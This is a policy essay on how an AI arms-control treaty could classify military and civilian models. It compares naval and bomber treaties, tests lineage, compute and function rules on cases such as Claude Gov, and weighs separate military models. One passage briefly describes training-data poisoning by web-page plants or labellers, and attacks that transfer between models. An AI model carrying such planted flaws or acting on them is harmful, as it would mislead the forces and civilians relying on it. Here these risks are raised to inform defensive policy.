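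### Where the comparison breaks down

The Hague and Chicago rules treat each ship or aircraft as having one status at a time. A liner, for example, stops carrying passengers when it enters naval service. But a bank and an army can run an AI model with identical weights at the same time.

Counting models would also be pointless because they are so easy to copy. SALT II counted launchers and bombers, and the Soviet Union would have had to alter its 31 tankers one by one. An army with one retrained model can put it on a thousand servers within a day. The Washington treaty's rules for disarming battleships would not work for models for the same reason. Inspectors could watch a navy remove a ship's guns, but watching an army delete a file would not assure them that it had no other copy.

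A satellite can photograph a bomb bay, but changes to a model's weights can't be seen from outside, because a data centre looks the same whichever version it is running. Inspectors with access could compare the versions' answers or weights, as researchers do to trace a model's origins, but that is much more intrusive than photographing an airfield. SALT II did not require either side to let foreign inspectors onto its air bases.

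An observable difference on a bomber was also hard to reverse. Cutting open sealed bomb bays on 31 aircraft would take time, and satellites might detect the work. The Japanese liners took more than a year to convert. A little fine-tuning can undo a change to a model much faster. A single H100 chip at half its top speed could do the arithmetic for a run of 3 million tokens on the earlier example model in about two hours, although the model would need more chips to fit in memory. A duty to announce a conversion "as soon as possible", or to mark an aircraft within six months, would be of little use against a change that an engineer can make in a few hours.

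In most of these treaties, as under American export rules, military status brought restrictions, so owners tried to make their equipment look civilian. A military exemption from AI inspections would instead give companies a reason to make their models look military. The Soviet Union could prove that a tanker was harmless by showing what it could no longer do, but a company claiming the exemption would have to prove that its model had no civilian use, which is almost never possible for a general-purpose model.

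The comparison works much better for the initial training run. A large run is slow and hard to hide, like building a ship and unlike changing its flag. Rules about construction are therefore more useful to a treaty on AI development than rules about command or use.

### What drafters could still borrow

The most useful idea in SALT II is that every aircraft of a listed type counted unless its owner could show a relevant difference. An AI treaty could similarly treat every variant of a listed base model as civilian, and so open to inspection, until a government proved otherwise. The parties could agree on named exceptions for the few systems that a government would never open to inspectors, as they did for the Tupolev-142. Named exceptions are less elegant than a general definition, but they are harder to extend to later products.

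Declared types would also work for AI models, with cryptographic hashes as the serial numbers. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, and nobody can work out the weights from the code. A company could therefore declare the hash of each government variant without revealing anything about the army's data. An inspector who found a model with an undeclared hash would know that somebody had altered it or failed to declare it.

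All copies of a model version have the same hash, so inspectors could not use it to count how many copies an army had. The hash would cover the system prompt and filters only if the company hashed those files too. An army could also show inspectors the declared file and run a different one in another building, much as the German companies moved stamps between aircraft.

Exhibitions would suit AI models quite well. Before delivering a variant, the company could run it beside its base model on its own premises and let the other parties' inspectors give both models the same prompts. The weights would not have to leave the premises, and a joint commission could hear complaints. START I let the owner choose the distinguishing features, but they had to be meaningful. An AI treaty should probably give inspectors more say in that choice, because differences in behaviour are so easy to produce.

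The 1922 committee examined each aircraft design before the manufacturer started building, which is close to the advance approval that Scher and colleagues propose for medium-sized training runs. Among these cases, it is the best precedent for a limit on development. But German firms kept their options open by submitting designs they might never build, and AI companies could do the same with training plans. The limits also became outdated because the Allies neglected the reviews. Production moved to countries where the committee had no authority, so a similar AI treaty would need to cover training that companies do abroad.

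Article XIV of the Washington treaty barred preparing merchant ships for conversion into warships, though shipbuilders could strengthen decks for 6-inch guns. Under a related rule in SALT II, neither side could turn unarmed pilotless aircraft into long-range cruise missiles, or the reverse. An AI treaty could adapt Article XIV to prevent companies from preparing civilian models for military conversion. It could forbid a company to use more than a small stated amount of an army's documents or test sets in a training run declared civilian. Inspectors who could see the training data would have a fair chance of enforcing such a rule during the initial run. The rule should also cover government laboratories, since the Japanese navy escaped Article XIV by preparing its own ships instead of merchant ones.

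The rule could do little about the general abilities of civilian equipment. A commercial liner had no guns and needed a stronger deck before it could carry large ones, but a capable commercial AI model may be useful in war without any such preparation.

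## What happens when the three tests are applied to the same models?

The negotiators of SALT II could check their definition of a heavy bomber by applying it to particular aircraft, such as the 31 Soviet tankers. Drafters of an AI treaty can try their tests on particular models in the same way. Suppose inspectors may examine every training run above a certain size, but military models are exempt.

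In this section, the lineage test covers any model whose weights descend from a model on civilian sale. The compute test exempts an army's variant if the company added training compute equal to more than a third of the base model's. The function test has two versions. The use version exempts a model used only for military work. The design version exempts a model only if the company specially designed it for military use or substantially modified it, as the European Court of Justice required in the turntable case.

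Two of the six cases are invented. One is the 200-billion-parameter example model after the company has given it 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning on military tasks, half as much as it used to train the base model. The other is a model that a company trains from scratch for a defence ministry, with no other customer.

In the table, "covered" means inspectors may examine the model as part of civilian development, and "exempt" means they may not. An asterisk marks a result that depends on undisclosed facts.

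| Case | Lineage | Compute | Function, by use | Function, by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | Covered: it ran GPT-4o at launch | Covered*: OpenAI announced no retraining | Covered: OpenAI offers it to government agencies in general | Covered*: no military feature announced |
| Claude Gov | Covered*: it probably descends from a commercial model or shares its initial run | Covered*: the advertised changes may need little training | Depends on the deployment*: intelligence and defence agencies both use it | Covered on the public evidence*: training records could change this |
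| A model matching the disputed "Mission Models" text | Covered*: OpenAI would probably start from a commercial model | Covered*: reducing refusals takes little training | Unclear*: the tasks are not described | Unclear*: the text states a purpose, but civilian agencies also want fewer refusals |
| Unmodified commercial model used in military targeting | Covered: the weights are the commercial ones | Covered: no training added | Exempt: targeting is military work | Covered: nobody designed it for war |
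| Variant with heavy military reinforcement learning | Covered: its weights descend from a commercial model | Exempt: 50 percent added | Exempt, if only the armed forces use it | Exempt: the company substantially modified it for war |
| Model trained from scratch for a defence ministry | Exempt: no civilian parent | Exempt: all of its training is new | Exempt, if the ministry uses it only for military work | Unclear: it may have much the same civilian uses as a commercial model |

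### Where the tests agree

All three tests cover ChatGPT Gov. This is the right result, but the case is easy because a government has little reason to hide an office assistant that runs a commercial model.

The tests also nearly agree about the ministry's own model, but in this case the result is bad for the treaty, because three of the four columns would exempt all of the model's training even though it could be as powerful as anything on sale. Only the design version leaves some doubt. A language model trained from scratch still needs an enormous amount of general text, so the ministry's model could probably handle a bank's correspondence as competently as it drafts military orders. A judge might then treat it like the turntable, which did not become military equipment just because an army wanted it.

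The lineage result would also be less certain if the contractor had trained the ministry's model on a commercial model's answers.

### Where they disagree

The tests disagree about the unmodified model used in targeting because they classify different things. Three columns classify the file of weights, which has not changed, while the use version classifies what an officer does with it. The tests would still disagree even if inspectors knew every fact about the case.

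This case is close to real practice. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that American forces have used models from major AI companies in classified environments to analyse targets in Iran. Those models answered questions about classified material but had not been trained on it. The article does not specify whether the companies had changed them in other ways.

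*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) would place a commercial model that ranks targets in a category that gets extra oversight, even if a human approves each decision. The category covers military systems that cannot work without machine learning, pose risks specific to AI as a result, and help to decide or advise on the use of lethal force. A treaty that used these criteria to define a military exemption would instead free from inspection the systems that worry Simmons-Edler and colleagues most.

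The tests disagree in a different way about the heavily retrained variant. The lineage test covers it because it descends from the base model, while the other tests exempt it because retraining has changed it so much. Both results have some merit, since the variant has inherited abilities as well as new ones. That is a reason to inspect both the variant and its base model, but a compute test that granted exemptions would excuse the variant from inspection.

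Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that controls on AI should be based on training data rather than compute. They consider compute thresholds a poor guide to what a model can do, because developers have matched large models with much less compute, and they think AI differs from other software because it learns from data. A test based on this view would depend on whether the company had trained a variant on military material. It would separate the heavily retrained variant from the unmodified model quite well. But military data is as easy to add as extra compute, so this test too is safer for adding inspections than for removing them.

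Much of the uncertainty about Claude Gov and the Mission Models comes from undisclosed facts about their training. The results might also change between versions. Each update is a newly trained model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), so one release of Claude Gov could be covered and the next exempt.

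The companies' own descriptions do not settle the question of design. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic writes that it built the models for "the unique needs of classified environments", which describes where they run more than what they do in a war. The Intercept found that the disputed OpenAI text refers to "national security problem sets" without defining them.

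In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) ordered its AI office to arrange deliveries so that the latest models reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. To add a third to the example model's training in 30 days, a company would need about 12,500 H100 chips running at half their top speed for the whole period, with no time left for testing. Although a leading developer has that many chips and could start before the public release, the deadline favours light retraining, so a compute test would probably cover most of what the department buys.

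### Three ways to combine the tests

No single test gives a good answer in all six cases, so drafters could use different tests for different parts of the treaty, or change who has to prove what.

| Combined rule | Shared base model's run | Heavy military retraining | Ministry's own run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover training and exempt only deployment | Inspected | Inspected if large | Inspected |
| Presume shared development unless the state shows otherwise | Inspected | Inspected | Exempt if the state proves separation |
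| Require separately trained military models | Inspected | Forbidden | Exempt |

**A treaty could cover training and exempt military deployment.** Inspectors could then examine every large training run, whoever ordered it, but not the systems that armed forces operate. Nobody would have to decide whether a model was military, only whether a deployment was, and the use version of the function test works fairly well for that.

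The National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA, for example, both began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Inspectors could examine the model's training once. The exemption would then keep them from inspecting the NSA's system, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, but it would not keep them from inspecting NASA's.

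Governments would object that a duty on a shared base model is also a duty on the armed forces that depend on it. If an inspection delayed the commercial release, the armed forces would get their new model late. Inspectors who found a way around the base model's restrictions might also have found a way to attack the military variant. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which such attacks carried over from one model to another, which gives this worry some technical support.

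The US government is unlikely to welcome conditions from foreign inspectors, since it has resisted much weaker limits from its own suppliers. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make the company supply Claude without its two restrictions. American judges have also been wary of interfering. In an earlier order in Anthropic's other case, the D.C. Circuit weighed one company's financial losses against "judicial management" of how the military obtains vital AI during a conflict, and left the designation in force while the case continued.

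The objection about delay is sound, but a deadline for inspectors would deal with much of it. The objection about secrets is weaker once the base model is on sale, because a rival can already buy access and look for flaws. It is stronger before release, or if inspectors can see the weights. Either way, the alternative to inspection is to exempt a model that banks and the public also use. The government chose to share that model because it was cheaper and better than one of its own, so it is reasonable to expect the government to accept some inspection in return.

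Drafters could instead presume shared development, using a rule like the one in SALT II. Every model would count as civilian until a state showed that it was developed separately. The state might have to show that the model had its own initial training run, that no civilian would receive it, and that nothing from it would go into a commercial product. Only the ministry's own model could qualify. Claude Gov would probably fail the first requirement, however much Anthropic had retrained it.

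This would let governments protect a truly secret project, which might persuade some to sign. But that project could be the largest training run in the world. Companies could also use defence contracts to shelter training runs whose results they meant to sell later. Secrecy could block inspection entirely, much as redactions kept The Intercept from reading OpenAI's final terms on Mission Models.

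The presumption would be safer if a successful declaration only changed how the training run was inspected. For example, inspectors could still measure how much compute the run used and count it towards any limit, without seeing the data or the finished model.

A treaty could forbid armed forces to use any model that shares weights with a commercial one. Of the six models, only the ministry's own would then be lawful for military work. Classification would be much easier because an army's model would have its own origin, compute and purpose. Some researchers already want this separation for reasons unrelated to a treaty.

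### Should armed forces have their own models?

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who criticised the Mission Models text, and two colleagues had already argued that military AI should be kept separate from commercial models. They were writing about software that helps armed forces gather intelligence and find targets. Developers often train commercial models on personal information, and the three fear that this information could help a military system, or an enemy with access to the same commercial model, to pick out individual people.

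They also worry about sabotage. An attacker can plant harmful examples on web pages that developers later collect for training. The people who label data or rate answers can also introduce flaws, by accident or on purpose. An army's variant could inherit these flaws. Military engineers normally have to trace every part of a safety-critical system to its source, and nobody can do that for a commercial model trained on much of the internet. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's then chief information officer, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

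The paper concludes only that insulation "may be necessary", and recommends that governments first assess whether they can develop military models without commercial sources and whether such models would be more accurate. It concedes that a military-only model would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could observe its answers might still extract information from it. A summary by the AI Now Institute goes further, saying that separate systems "will be necessary".

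Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one of whom works at the U.S. Army War College, want to separate civilian and military AI mainly to protect civilian research. They expect governments to restrict publications, travel and hiring as the two grow closer, and they worry that students will end up doing classified work they didn't choose. They recommend that universities and companies disclose military funding and commit to keeping civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and money separate. Each institution would write its own rules, because the researchers do not think one policy could suit them all. The recommendation is not legally binding, but a company that followed it fully could not adapt its commercial model for an army.

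Sharing also puts civilian property at risk in a war. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that nobody has settled how this applies to models, training data and computing centres that serve both military and civilian markets. The conflict between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026 brought the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*. Building separate models for government use would reduce the risk to civilian property only if those models also ran in different buildings from the commercial ones.

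Defence officials' case for commercial models begins with how quickly companies improve them. The Department of War wrote in its January strategy that it cannot work with models that are "months or years old". It plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI. Vincent reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters that relying on Anthropic alone had been a mistake, because the leading company can change every month. The armed forces would have the same problem if they relied only on a separately trained military model and it fell behind. On this view, they should buy several commercial models and replace any that fall behind.

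Officials also want those models "for all lawful uses". They argue that elected leaders and the law, not a company's contract terms, should decide what the armed forces may do. Khlaaf partly agrees. She told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions about warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility. But the Pentagon wants to remove the company's restrictions and keep its model, while Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that a commercial model belongs in such a system.

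Most military office work offers little reason for a strict separation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* that GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by the end of August. A person familiar with how OpenAI's customers use its products told the magazine that most military work is unclassified, routine paperwork in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting. Few of the dangers that Khlaaf and colleagues describe arise when a clerk summarises a supply contract.

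Moving quickly also leaves less time for careful testing. Khlaaf said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon's contracts with the four AI companies allowed. She also noted that the department had halved its office for operational testing. A 30-day deadline makes careful testing harder, and using a separate model wouldn't make the deadline easier to meet. But a separate model might be replaced less often, which would give testers more time with each version.

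### What separate training would cost

In the worked example, training the base model would take about 27 million chip-hours on H100s running at half speed, which would cost $54 million at $2 an hour. Fine-tuning a copy on a billion tokens of army documents would take about 670 chip-hours and cost about $1,350. Training a separate model would take about 40,000 times as much computing as fine-tuning a copy.

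The full cost would be much higher, because the $54 million covers only the final training run, not staff, data, failed experiments or the company's usual post-training. A leading system can cost more in total than the Pentagon's 2025 contracts offered any one company. The United States could afford its own model, but it would have to pay again each time it wanted to catch up with the commercial leaders.

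Most countries could not build even one advanced AI model on their own. Tech Policy Press describes "middle powers" as states with real military ambitions in AI but without the money or industry to own every part of the technology. These states would have good reason not to sign a treaty that required separate military models, because they would have to choose between weaker systems and a military model bought from a larger power.

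Khlaaf and colleagues offer a partial answer. They argue that a narrow model built for one military purpose can do that job better than a general one, so military models need not all be large. General models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the argument is now weaker for planning and analysis, but it may still hold for a model used with a small drone's camera. Such a model might be too small for the treaty to cover, in which case it would need no exemption.

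Requiring separate training runs for large general models used by militaries would work against a treaty meant to limit dangerous training. One large run can now serve banks, ministries and armies. If every army needed its own, there would be more large runs, and more of them would be secret. The rule would also be hard to enforce where weights are already public. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, a system for command and targeting that Scale AI has demonstrated. Any army can download one of Meta's Llama models and retrain it in secret.

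The case for separation is therefore stronger for systems that choose targets than for military AI in general. A government could adopt separation for those systems for the sake of its own security, whether or not a treaty required it.

### An illustrative clause

A rule that covers all large training runs and exempts only deployment is the easiest of the three to write. The following clause is an illustration that does not come from any treaty or proposal, and its threshold is only an example.

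> **Illustrative clause** (1) Inspectors may examine any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, whoever orders it. All later runs that retrain the same model count together as one run. (2) A state may close to inspectors any system that its armed forces operate, including its instructions, filters, requests and answers. (3) If a run uses secret data, inspectors may check the run's size and the model it started from, but may not read the data.

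Claude Gov is a useful first case because so little is known about how Anthropic made it. Under paragraph 1, inspectors could examine the initial training run whether Anthropic had started from the finished commercial model or an earlier copy, since either would come from a run that the clause covers. Anthropic would then declare how much later training it had done, and nobody would inspect that training if it totaled less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under paragraph 2, the Pentagon could keep inspectors out of the classified network without anyone having to rule on whether Claude Gov was a military model.

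To check Anthropic's declaration, inspectors would need reliable records of what all the company's chips had been doing. About 780 H100 chips running for a month at half speed could reach the limit, and a large developer could hide that many among its other work. The clause would also not help a rival government that worried mainly about what Claude Gov was willing to do, because reducing refusals can take very little compute.

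The trial also exposes a drafting mistake. Intelligence agencies use Claude too, and some, such as the CIA, are not part of the armed forces. Paragraph 2 would leave their systems open to foreign inspectors, which no American government would accept. The drafters would have to add intelligence services and then decide whether a domestic security agency counted as one.

The variant with heavy reinforcement learning is a harder case. Its later training used 24 times the limit, so paragraph 1 applies even though the work was entirely military. A similar model may soon exist. The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the Pentagon is discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. A copy of the model would go to an accredited data centre, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare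 cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon would first try the method on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. The reported plans include no compute figure.

If the company's own staff could rarely read the data, foreign inspectors could not, so what they saw would depend on paragraph 3. They could check a hash to confirm which base model the company had loaded, and estimate the run's size from power meters and chip records. The government would still have to let them into a secret site.

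At the end, the inspectors would know that somebody had given a commercial model 50% more training, but not whether the reinforcement learning had rewarded it for planning supply routes or for breaking into power stations. To find out, they would have to question the finished variant before the army installed it. The government might refuse, because the answers could reveal what the model had learned from classified reports. If it did, the clause would limit how much the army trained its model but not what it trained the model to do.
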